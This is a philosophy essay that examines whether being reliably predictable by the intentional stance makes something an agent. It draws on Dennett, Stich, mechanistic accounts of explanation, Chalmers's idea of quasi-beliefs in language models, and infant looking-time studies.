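# Why predicting behaviour does not establish agency: the limits of prediction-based accounts of agents

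## What it means to define an agent by prediction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act. Few people object to this definition, because it leaves open what acting is. Acid acts on metal, so in a loose sense even acid is an agent. Philosophers usually mean something that does things on purpose. A woman who walks to the fridge because she wants milk and thinks there is some inside is an agent in this narrower sense, while a stone rolling down a hill is not. Dogs, clams, thermostats and chess programs fall somewhere in between, so a test would be useful for classifying them.

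One popular test of agency is to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, and see whether it does what you would then expect. A prediction-based account holds that being an agent consists in reliably passing this test. The best-known source of such accounts is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. ("Intentional" is a technical term here, and describes any state that is about something, such as a belief about milk.) Dennett wrote mostly about what it takes to have beliefs and desires, but this also covers agency, since on his view a thing with beliefs and desires acts to get what it wants. He claimed much less in 1971 than he did ten years later.

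### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) starts from a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. She has three ways to do this.

Taking the physical stance means predicting the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. The player would trace the energy of her input through the circuits until the machine typed its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but a computer has far too many variables for it to work in practice. The physical stance is the right one when something breaks. For example, the player needs no knowledge of chess to predict that an unplugged computer will not answer.

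Someone taking the design stance predicts the machine's behaviour from its design and ignores its materials. A player with a copy of the program can work out the machine's reply by following the instructions by hand. She can do this at several levels of detail, from strategy-generators and consequence-testers down to multipliers and dividers, and then to transistors and switches. At every level she assumes that each part works as designed, so her prediction may fail if a transistor has burnt out. Only the physical stance would have let her foresee that failure.

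By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. A player can still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it. She needs to know the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the constraints on it (the rules and the position) and the information it has. If it has a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, for example, a different move may be the rational one. She assumes that the machine works and is well designed, so a flaw in the program can make her prediction wrong. Dennett called such predictions precarious but thought that no other kind was manageable against a good program.

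Nothing in the computer changes when the player switches stances. She can take the intentional stance when she plays against it, the design stance when she wants to improve it, and the physical stance when she has to repair it.

### The intentional strategy, step by step

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned the chess player's method into a general recipe:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
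2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

In the 1971 paper's example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. If we assume the mouse is rational, it should believe that the cat and the cheese are there, because it can see them, and it should want to eat and to stay alive. So we predict that it will go right. Someone can make this prediction without knowing anything about maze experiments or mouse brains, and would be astonished if mice generally did otherwise.

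The predictions depend heavily on what a thing "ought" to believe and want. Dennett's rule for beliefs was that a thing believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. People in a room, for example, could count the spectacle-wearers and trouser-wearers, but nobody knows the ratio because nobody cares about it. For desires, he began with a familiar list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation, entertainment) and added whatever the thing believes to be a means to these. He allowed for false beliefs and strange desires, but each needs a special explanation. For instance, a man in a bar wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. Dennett also started by assuming that the thing is perfectly rational, and revised this downwards when it behaved less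 rationally than expected.

Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour is circular. Standing under a tree is evidence that a man believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry, and it is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett saw this circularity and thought evolution broke it, because natural selection favours creatures that mostly believe what is true and want what is good for them. An observer who knows what a creature needs can therefore make a first guess at its beliefs and desires, even on another planet.

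Dennett thought the strategy worked on a very wide range of things, from people to lightning. It works on people nearly all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and on birds, fish and spiders. It also works on clams, which stay shut as long as they "believe" there is danger nearby. A gardener where spring storms come late can use it to pick apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes falls for a second-best one, so you can protect a water pump by putting a more obvious path beside it.

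### From a useful trick to a definition

In 1971 Dennett gave a modest definition of an intentional system, as anything whose behaviour someone could, "at least sometimes", explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of a person trying to predict it, and that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is pragmatic. When people doubted that the chess computer really had beliefs, he replied that he had not claimed this in his definition. The predictions are the same whether one calls the ascribed states beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

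Ten years later, Dennett had strengthened nearly every part of this account. An intentional system was now one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, so one or two lucky guesses were not enough. He now held that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being a believer than being predictable in this way. He also tried to remove the account's relativity to an observer. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, he argued, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter, because the regularities it picks out are really there.

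*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay posted to the web forum LessWrong in 2021, explicitly applies this view to agents. It defines an agent as a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts, and treats all questions about how the system produces that behaviour as secondary. It also claims that a system more or less stops looking like an agent to someone who understands its inner workings perfectly, or remains one only under one possible model among others. Dennett, by contrast, had called it intolerable that a thing should be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. These two positions are easy to confuse, but a defender of prediction-based accounts has to choose between them.

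### The policy, the evidence and the definition

People who discuss the intentional stance tend to conflate three claims. The policy claim is that treating a thing as an agent is a useful way to predict its behaviour. The evidence claim is that the success of such predictions is a reason to think the thing is an agent. The constitution claim is that being an agent just is being predictable in this way.

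The lightning example shows how much these claims differ. On the policy claim, the electrician is right to reason as he does because the pump survives. On the evidence claim, the pump's survival is weak evidence that lightning wants things, and what physicists know about electrical discharge easily outweighs it. On the constitution claim, lightning would want things if the strategy predicted it richly and reliably enough, and no discovery about electrons could show otherwise. Dennett need not accept that lightning is an agent, because a few rough predictions are hardly voluminous. But he has to exclude it because of how poorly the strategy predicts it, not because of what lightning is.

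The 1971 paper argues for the policy claim and the 1981 paper for the constitution claim. The evidence claim resembles a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff. On this view, people are justified in ascribing mental states to an animal if doing so gives the best explanation of its behaviour. Someone can hold this view and still think that the mental states are distinct from the behaviour.

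Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, draw a related distinction, taken from the philosopher William Child. On a constitutive view, having beliefs just is being interpretable as having them. On a non-constitutive view, anything interpretable in this way has beliefs, but it may have them for some other reason. The weaker view is enough for their question of whether some AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a program that steers a character through a simulated town by combining a language model with a written memory and a planning routine. The character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character went round the town inviting the other residents and asking what they would like to do there. It is hard to say what all those conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude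 that, on every viable theory of this family, such programs have beliefs and desires, whatever their internal structure.

Only the constitution claim makes an account of agency prediction-based, and it is the main target of the objection. It also gets the least support from the facts people usually cite for it. The intentional stance works on mice and chess programs, which is a very good argument for the policy claim. A falling barometer is a useful guide to storms and good evidence that one is coming, but it is not what a storm consists in.

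### The lectern and the thermostat

Predictability alone cannot be the criterion for agency, as an example from Dennett shows. Suppose the lectern in a lecture hall is a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay where it is, which it does. If that correct prediction were enough to make the lectern an intentional system, everything would be one.

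Dennett argued that taking the intentional stance towards a lectern adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance yields predictions that nobody could practically get by another method. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that thermometers would also count as having beliefs and desires. They require that ascribing these states to a thing explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does.

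The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern, because the intentional stance does help some people predict what it will do. A householder who knows nothing about wiring can say that the thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, and she will be right every time. An engineer can predict the same thing without mentioning beliefs. If having beliefs depended on whether the stance helps a particular observer, the thermostat would have beliefs for the householder and none for the engineer. Dennett raised this difficulty himself. He rejected that kind of relativity, so he needed a different way to separate thermostats from people.

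For Dennett, a thermostat differs from a person in how much its connections to the world pin down what its beliefs are about. We might credit a thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. If we connected the same device to a water tank or the controls of a train, its "belief" about temperature would become one about water level or speed, though nothing inside it had changed. We could then give the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do, and it becomes harder to interpret its states as being about anything other than heat and this room. People are at the far end of the same scale, and Dennett insisted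 that no single point on it marks where real representation of the world begins.

A fair statement of the objection should acknowledge that Dennett took inner workings into account. He thought that rich and versatile behaviour severely constrains the inner workings of anything that can produce it. But on his account, someone first finds a thing on which the strategy works, and only then interprets some of its inner states as representations, based on how they help regulate its behaviour.

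Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter requirement, his unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. In every case it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those cases. The intentional description therefore adds something. For a thermostat it seems to add nothing, since one simple mechanism explains every closing of the switch. I think most readers will agree that Bennett's condition improves on the lectern reply, because it depends on what unifies the behaviour and not on who happens to understand wiring.

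### Powers, mechanisms and single movements

Some old thermostats contain a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other when it warms, so the strip bends. The capacity to bend when warmed is a causal power, which is a capacity a thing has, because of what it is like, to bring about certain effects in certain conditions. The strip has this power even if it sits in a drawer at a steady temperature and never bends. The strip, the contact it touches, the wires to the boiler and the way they interact make up the thermostat's mechanism, the organised parts that produce its behaviour. A householder who says that the thermostat "believes" the room is warm can predict correctly what the boiler will do without knowing about the mechanism or the strip's causal power.

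Dennett acknowledged that people can know how to use a predictive method without knowing why it works. He imagined that astrology accurately predicted the lives of some people, whom he called astrological systems. Anyone could learn the method from the astrologers' books, but even the astrologers might not know why it worked on those people. He said the same of the intentional strategy and human beings. He thought the explanation that evolution has designed people to be rational was true but told us very little, and that "we just do not know" how the machinery does it.

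Dennett had gone further in the earlier paper. If a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, he predicted, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He observed that this prediction would be just as safe for Martians we could talk to, because it rests on what a rational being ought to answer, and so it reveals nothing about human psychology in particular. He concluded that the success of such a prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of the system's design.

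Being an agent depends on what something can do, so a woman is still an agent while she sleeps. But agents also make movements that are not actions, such as sneezes, so whether a movement is an action has to be judged for each event. Suppose the woman wakes and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she knew nothing about. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are a single event, described in two ways. The event is her action because it is intentional under at least one description, turning on the light, even though she alerted the burglar unintentionally. The standard theory in the field also requires that the right mental states, such as her desire to see, cause the movement in the right way.

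Dennett's criterion is for deciding which systems are agents. It judges a system over a large body of behaviour and can leave open whether a single movement is an action. If a man is about to sit down and a stranger shoves him into the chair, he ends up where one would predict using the intentional strategy. One has to know what moved him to see that he did not perform the action of sitting down.

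Objectors to prediction-based accounts argue that when we say the intentional stance has succeeded, we mean that a thing did what an adult human would expect of a rational being. We can say this without understanding the causal powers that produced the behaviour. In the objectors' view, an account that stops there leaves agency impoverished, because it describes how agents look to a competent observer and omits what enables them to act.

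## The objection and its premises

Critics have put this complaint in many ways. As a numbered argument, it goes as follows:

1. On a prediction-based account, a system is an agent if and only if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational.
2. People judge whether such predictions succeed by what an adult human would expect of a rational being.
3. Systems with very different causal powers can all pass this test.
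4. Being an agent consists at least partly in having certain causal powers.
5. So passing the test neither shows that anyone understands a system's causal powers nor settles whether the system is an agent.

The claim about understanding follows from steps 1 to 3. If a householder has a bimetal-strip thermostat and her neighbour has a digital one, both can predict correctly when the heating will come on by saying that the thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. Neither could work out from her success which kind of device she has, so her success does not show that she understands how it works. The conclusion depends almost entirely on step 3. If step 2 is true, it helps to explain why people can succeed without such understanding, but the conclusion would be the same if Martians set the standard.

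Dennett could accept all of this, because he had already said that a successful prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design. An objection that stopped here would only restate his view.

The claim about agency needs step 4. Without it, someone could say that both thermostats are agents, or that neither is, and that their inner workings make no difference. Dennett rejects step 4 because he thinks being a believer is just being predictable in the right way. He can agree that every agent has causal powers, since nothing could behave in a rich and versatile way without them, but he denies that having those powers is what makes it an agent.

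Even with step 4, the argument has a gap. An octopus and a dog have very different nervous systems, but both look for food and most people would call both agents. Perhaps agency requires only powers that the two animals share, so showing that agents differ internally is not enough. Objectors need to strengthen step 3 to claim that some systems pass the test but lack the powers that agency requires, and they need to give examples of such systems.

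Step 4 is also too weak as it stands. A mouse's tendency to go where there is cheese and no cat is itself a causal power, and anything that the intentional strategy reliably predicts has some such tendency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss dispositionalism, the view that having beliefs and desires means being disposed to behave in the appropriate ways. They point out that a narrow version of this view agrees with Dennett that what matters is how a thing is disposed to act. A narrow dispositionalist could therefore accept step 4 without changing their view. For the objection to have any force, step 4 has to be about the powers that underlie the disposition, which in this example are whatever in the mouse makes it go towards the cheese.

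### Does step 4 beg the question?

An argument begs the question if one of its premises assumes its conclusion. A defender of Dennett can say that step 4 does this, because the dispute is about whether agency consists in being predictable, and step 4 simply asserts that it consists partly in something else.

A car is fast if it can reach high speeds, whatever kind of engine it has, but a ring that looks like gold is gold only if it contains the right atoms. An account of agency that ignores inner workings could be exactly right if agency is like speed, but if agency is like gold, behaviour is only a guide to it. Step 4 is in effect the claim that agency is at least partly like gold. Objectors cannot establish this by repeating that prediction is not explanation, because someone who defines a fast car by its speed is not trying to explain how the car reaches that speed.

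But objectors can argue for step 4 from judgements that both sides share. In *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, a master's thesis on whether people can be responsible for what they do if they are mechanisms, Puttergill (1997) described two versions of a story in which a woman called Josephine smashes a Ming vase. In one, she has an epileptic seizure while holding it. In the other, she covets the vase, knows she can never own it, and breaks it so that nobody else can enjoy it. The movements look much the same, but only the spiteful one is an action. To avoid begging the question, Puttergill pointed out that everyone in the debate agrees there is no action where no intentional explanation is true.

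According to Puttergill, such an explanation is true of one breakage and false of the other because the relevant belief and desire must play a part in producing the movement. If Josephine were about to smash the vase out of spite when a seizure made her break it, the prediction would come true without her having acted, as it would for the man shoved into the chair he was about to sit in.

It is also not enough for a belief to cause the movement. In another of Puttergill's examples, a man freezes because he believes a car is about to hit a pedestrian. His belief causes him to freeze but gives him no reason to. If he shouts a warning instead, the same belief helps make sense of what he does. So the powers in step 4 would have to include a capacity to act for reasons, not just a capacity of inner states to move the body.

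These examples concern single movements, while Dennett's criterion concerns whole systems. Josephine is an agent in both versions of the story, even if she did not break the vase in one of them. But a short argument leads from the examples to step 4. If an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and acting requires the right sort of cause, then an agent must be able to produce movements through that sort of cause. This argument does not assume its conclusion. Dennett could still reply that the two breakages differ in what we should predict next. For example, a woman having a seizure will not step away from the broken pieces or invent an excuse. The dispute would then be about whether a difference in causes always produces some difference in behaviour, and whether it would matter if it did not.

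Puttergill wanted a much stronger premise. He thought that when people hold each other responsible, they use what he called the folk stance, an intentional stance different from Dennett's. On the intuitive view he defended, a person is responsible only if the explanation of her behaviour stops with her. A thermostat fails this test because earlier events in its surroundings cause what it does. The same test may also rule out any animal whose behaviour has earlier causes, and perhaps every human being. Objectors to prediction-based accounts do not need this premise, because step 4 requires only that an agent have certain powers, whether or not those powers have causes of their own.

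### Why prediction is not explanation

The claim about understanding depends on the difference between predicting something and explaining it. Many philosophers of science once thought this difference was slight. For Carl Hempel (1905–1997), explaining an event meant deducing it from general laws and particular facts. We can explain why a metal bar got longer, for example, by citing the law that metals expand when heated and the fact that somebody heated the bar. Anyone who knew both beforehand could have used the same deduction to predict that the bar would get longer. Hempel therefore held that explanations and predictions have the same structure and differ only in whether the deduction comes before or after the event. If he was right, a person who can deduce a mouse's movements from general truths about rational creatures can also explain those movements.

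The best-known counterexample to Hempel's thesis is a flagpole. If we know the sun's angle, we can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow as reliably as the length of the shadow from the height. But the height explains the length of the shadow, not the other way round. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both the fall and the storm.

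In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel still maintained that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he allowed that the other half of his thesis, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, was open to question. One of his examples was the small white spots inside the cheek that reliably come before the other symptoms of measles. A doctor can use them to predict a rash, but they do not seem to explain it.

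These examples prove that we can predict things without explaining them, but not that predictions from the intentional stance fail to explain. A barometer needle does not cause storms, but a mouse's desire for cheese may well cause it to go right. We want to know whether the desire is more like the needle or the air pressure, but we cannot learn this from successful predictions, because the needle and the pressure both predict storms well.

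### Models that fit without explaining

Philosophers known as new mechanists think that, at least in biology and neuroscience, explaining something means describing the mechanism that produces it. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism, and that otherwise it only redescribes the phenomenon.

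One of the models they examined describes how people coordinate their hands. If you wag your two index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point they switch to moving in mirror image. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model captures this in one equation:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle: 0 degrees for the mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for the windscreen-wiper movement. The windscreen-wiper movement is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4. The model assumes that this ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so it predicts a sudden switch to the mirror-image movement. But φ is a measurement of behaviour, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit it. None of them stands for a nerve or a muscle, so on Kaplan and Craver's test the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

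Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, describes a wider class of models, which she calls global models, that mechanists reject for the same reason. A global model consists of a single principle about which outputs a system will produce from which inputs, and treats everything in between as a black box. The intentional strategy adds beliefs and desires between what the mouse sees and what it does, but an observer works these out from what the mouse ought to think and want, without looking inside it. A mechanist will want to know whether anything in the mouse corresponds to these beliefs and desires.

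Some philosophers argue that explanations need not describe mechanisms. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) argues that Kaplan and Craver's framework cannot accommodate a mathematical model that neuroscientists use in explanations. She thinks the model provides what Robert Batterman calls a minimal model explanation, which explains why many different systems behave alike by showing that the differences between them do not matter. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) similarly argues that psychological models of abilities such as recognising and categorising objects can meet the standards of good explanation even though they are not mechanistic.

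A defender of Dennett could use both arguments. Perhaps we can explain why a mouse turned right by citing its beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about its neurons. And perhaps there is a minimal model explanation of why mice, octopuses and chess programs all behave rationally. But the defender would have to show why the differences between them do not matter, and a long run of correct predictions does not show this. The claim about understanding still holds in a narrow form, which is that successful prediction does not show that we understand the causal powers behind the behaviour, though we may understand the behaviour in some other way.

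### The case against as-if models

Some researchers have tried to formalise the intentional stance mathematically. In their models, a system counts as an agent if an outside observer can interpret its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) criticise this approach in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They trace it to Simon McGregor, who in 2016 looked for an alternative to an earlier definition of agency that he thought was hard to formalise. Under that earlier definition, an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and has its own goals or norms. McGregor's alternative does not require a model of how an act begins.

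Ohmura and colleagues see this as a serious omission. Citing Kaplan and Craver, they argue that predicting data with the intentional stance differs from finding causal mechanisms. They also argue that approaches which give beliefs and desires no causal role cannot scientifically explain how mental processes work.

They also think that as-if models give different results for different observers. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and what they call agent-determinism, in which a system's behaviour depends partly on laws of its own. An observer who only looks for pursuit of a goal might count a heating controller as an agent, while one who expects an agent to generate new goals might not. This objection seems weaker than the one about mechanisms, because the two observers disagree about what "agent" means and can settle this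 by saying in advance which level they have in mind.

The most precise part of the paper concerns what better predictions prove. Let x be the physical state of a system, such as the activity of all its nerve cells, and let X be a higher-level state that depends entirely on x, as a belief might. So X = b(x), where b is some function. If we leave out influences from outside, the simplest case is one where the next physical state depends only on the present one:

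x(t+1) = p(x(t))

In this case X has no effect on anything. Adding X to the rule, so that x(t+1) = p(x(t), X(t)), does not give it one, because X(t) is just b(x(t)), and substituting that leaves a rule about x alone. A scientist who cannot measure every nerve cell may well predict better with X than without it, but Ohmura and colleagues argue that this would not be evidence that X causes anything.

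The algebra is correct, but it applies to far more than beliefs. The temperature of a pan of water depends entirely on what its molecules are doing, so the same argument implies that temperature has no effects, yet most people would say that water can scald you because of its temperature. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that living things contain mechanisms that respond to temperature and acidity, but they set these aside as hardware. Dennett's defenders could reasonably be satisfied if beliefs were as causally effective as temperature.

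Ohmura and colleagues want a stronger kind of cause, and propose a mechanism for it. Their proposed system has two neural networks, X and Y, and a coded list that specifies an equation between them, such as XY = YX, which means that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. The system measures how far the equation is from being true and adjusts the networks to reduce the error. The list changes according to its own law, and each change gives the system a new equation to satisfy. Ohmura and colleagues identify this law with the "I" that starts an action.

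A critic could reply that the list has to be stored somewhere. If we count the physical store as part of x, we can make the same substitution as before, and the higher level drops out again. Ohmura and colleagues maintain that physical causes can be complete even if the causes at any single level are not, but this does not obviously answer the critic. They also say it is unclear how anyone could intervene on such a list in a real brain. But their criticism of as-if models does not depend on their own model, because someone can agree that prediction does not reveal mechanisms without accepting the mechanism they propose.

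### The scientist and the blob

A thought experiment from the literature on as-if agency shows that we can predict a thing's behaviour by attributing goals to it, without knowing its inner causes. A scientist who has no concept of beliefs or goals, and can reason only about physical objects, is studying a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and, within five seconds, drops out of one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. In more than 90% of trials, the blob ends up under the chute that the ball comes out of. The blob never moves faster than a certain speed.

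The scientist wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. She knows nothing about how it works, so she reasons backwards from where it will probably finish. If it will end up under the left chute, and is too slow to cross the floor in the last two seconds, it must be on the left at three seconds.

She can put a number on this reasoning. Suppose that half the balls start in a way that should send them left, that 99% of balls come out of the expected chute, and that the blob finishes under the ball 90% of the time. Then the blob finishes under the unexpected chute in at most 11% of trials (the 10% where it misses the ball plus the 1% where the ball goes astray). Even if all of these fell in the half of trials where the ball should go left, they would make up only 22% of that half. So when the ball should go left, the blob goes left at least 78% of the time.

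Now suppose the slope is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum. The scientist shuts the box once the ball is rolling, then uses a magnet to divert the ball from the left chute to the right. As far as she knows, nothing could carry information about this change to the blob. She therefore predicts that the blob will go left, as it would have if she hadn't diverted the ball, and it does. We would say that the blob wanted to be under the ball and had a false belief about where the ball would land.

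So predictions based on goals, and even on something like false beliefs, can work without knowledge of inner causes. But the scientist does need some causal knowledge, namely which outside influences can reach the blob. She can also infer that something in the blob turns information about how the ball started into a movement towards the correct chute. She cannot learn from her predictions what this is, or whether the blob really wants anything. The example also raises a difficulty for step 2, because she never asks what an adult human would expect.

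### Is understanding a skill?

One reply to the objection is that someone who takes the intentional stance understands more than the objectors admit. The philosopher Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skills to use it, and one sign of this is that they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often.

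People who use the intentional stance seem to have a skill of this kind. Without calculation or neuroscience, someone watching Dennett's mouse can see at once that it will go right, that it would go left if the cat and the cheese swapped places, and that it might stay put if there were a cat at each hole. If understanding is a matter of skilful use, it is hard to deny that she understands the mouse.

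This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the intentional stance gives no understanding at all. It is weaker against step 5, which is about understanding causal powers, because the watcher's skill would be the same whatever was going on inside the mouse. De Regt requires an explanation as well as a skill, so he does not equate understanding with successful prediction. If an oracle always told us correctly what the mouse would do next, we would have perfect predictions and still not understand the mouse.

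### Quasi-beliefs

Another reply is to keep the predictions but claim less about what they show. The philosopher David Chalmers does this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that we can understand conversational AI systems as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. For example, a programmer might interpret a language model as quasi-believing that it is writing code for Linux rather than Windows. This would help her predict what code it will write, without her having to decide whether a language model can really believe anything.

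Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief in the same way that interpretivists such as Dennett define belief. Interpretivists offer the definition as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers only stipulates what he means by a new word. Finding a system that has quasi-beliefs but no real beliefs would not refute his stipulation, so we can only ask whether the new word is useful.

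Some people might say that language models are too erratic to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough, even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them.

Quasi-beliefs let us claim that treating a thing as an agent is a useful way to predict it (the policy claim) without claiming that this is all there is to being an agent (the constitution claim). The objection then no longer applies, because calling something a quasi-agent doesn't imply that it is an agent. But we still need to know which quasi-agents are agents. Even ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s that turned people's statements into questions, might count as having quasi-desires, since we can interpret its questions as those of something that wants to hear more. If we want to say that a woman asking about her friend's mother has something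 ELIZA lacks, we need to know what it is.

The term "quasi-belief" is also easy to misuse. Saying that a language model quasi-believes something leaves open whether it really believes it, but saying that the model has *only* quasi-beliefs means claiming that it has no real ones. That claim needs an argument, and step 4 could be one of its premises.

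## The adult human as the standard of successful prediction

Following Dennett's recipe requires judging what a thing ought to believe and want, and the judge is nearly always an adult human. Even if the resulting predictions are objectively true or false, they come from a person's idea of good sense, which is why step 2 of the objection mentions adults.

Predictions from the intentional stance depend more on the observer's own idea of sensible behaviour in some cases than in others. The rules of chess define winning, so two strong players will mostly agree on the best move, and so would a Martian who had learnt the rules. No such rule settles how much danger from a cat a mouse should risk for a piece of cheese. If Dennett's mouse sits in a corner for an hour, one observer may say that any sensible mouse would wait for the cat to leave. Another may have expected a sensible mouse to dash for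 the cheese, and will conclude that the intentional stance has failed.

### Likeness or rationality?

The American philosopher Stephen Stich doubted that people ascribe beliefs by asking what an ideally rational being would think. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), he gave the example of a boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives a customer the wrong change. Most people easily understand that the boy meant to give the right change but got his sum wrong. His mistake is harder to explain if we assume he is rational, because a rational boy who knew the price and recognised the coin would not have made it. Stich suggested that we start from ourselves instead, and we can understand the boy's mistake because we have made similar ones.

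If Stich was right, the less a creature resembles us, the harder we should find it to say what it believes. He gave an example two years later in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. As a young woman, Mrs T was shocked by the assassination of President McKinley. In old age she lost most of her memory. She could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was dead. It seems wrong to say either that she believed he was assassinated or that she had no such belief. Animals and young children raise the same difficulty. A dog may dig for a bone it buried, but it knows nothing about skeletons, so it is unclear whether it believes that what it buried is a bone.

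Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that the standard is rationality, not resemblance to us. He used "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking, which need not be perfectly consistent. In his more detailed version of the lemonade story, the boy charges 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. The boy may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, or he may be wrong about what one of the coins is worth. Dennett thought that there might be no right answer as to which mistaken belief he has. To explain the slip, we would have to look at how the boy does sums, and so give up the intentional stance.

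An example from chess supports Dennett here. A weak player who expects a strong program to find the best move is not basing that prediction on what she would do in its place, since she would probably blunder.

Other cases support Stich. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, although the right answer is five. Someone who felt tempted to say "ten cents" herself can predict this mistake, but someone who only asks what a rational being would say cannot. Dennett would tell her to start by assuming perfect rationality and then revise downwards. But she cannot work out from the idea of rationality that people will say ten cents and not twenty. She has to learn that from people. So even if we start by assuming rationality, we rely on our knowledge of human beings to correct our predictions, and we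 have much less knowledge of this kind about octopuses.

### What babies expect

Very young children seem to share part of the standard. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, using the fact that babies look longer at things that surprise them. One group of twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. A control group saw the same jump with no barrier between the circles. Both groups then saw two scenes without a barrier. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other it jumped over nothing.

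The babies who had seen the barrier looked longer at the pointless jump, even though they had already watched that movement many times. The control group looked equally long at both scenes. Gergely and colleagues concluded that babies of this age can judge whether an action is a rational way to reach a goal, and so can take the intentional stance.

A more recent experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* had a similar result. Twenty-four twelve-month-olds watched a helper clear a character's path to an object. The character then either went straight to the object or took an unnecessary detour, and the babies looked longer at the detour. The data were about 324 times more likely if babies expect the efficient route than if they do not.

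It is less clear what the babies were thinking. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the 1995 result but rejected the conclusion, writing that rationality "is the business of the adult". In their view, taking the shortest path shows only motor competence, the ability to adjust one's movements when a target or an obstacle moves. A baby who expects this of the circle has ascribed a goal to it, but need not have ascribed any beliefs. They also thought Dennett was wrong to explain such adjustments by beliefs, because most follow automatically once a creature perceives a change.

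Two members of the original team, Csibra and Gergely, later proposed a more modest interpretation in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. They compared two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions the chicken's state of mind before it set off. They proposed that babies start with explanations of the first kind, which they call teleological. On this view, a baby relates the action to its outcome and to the obstacles in the way, and expects the most efficient route, without needing to think about the circle's mind or what causes it to move. Csibra and Gergely conceded that their evidence could not rule out that babies ascribe desires.

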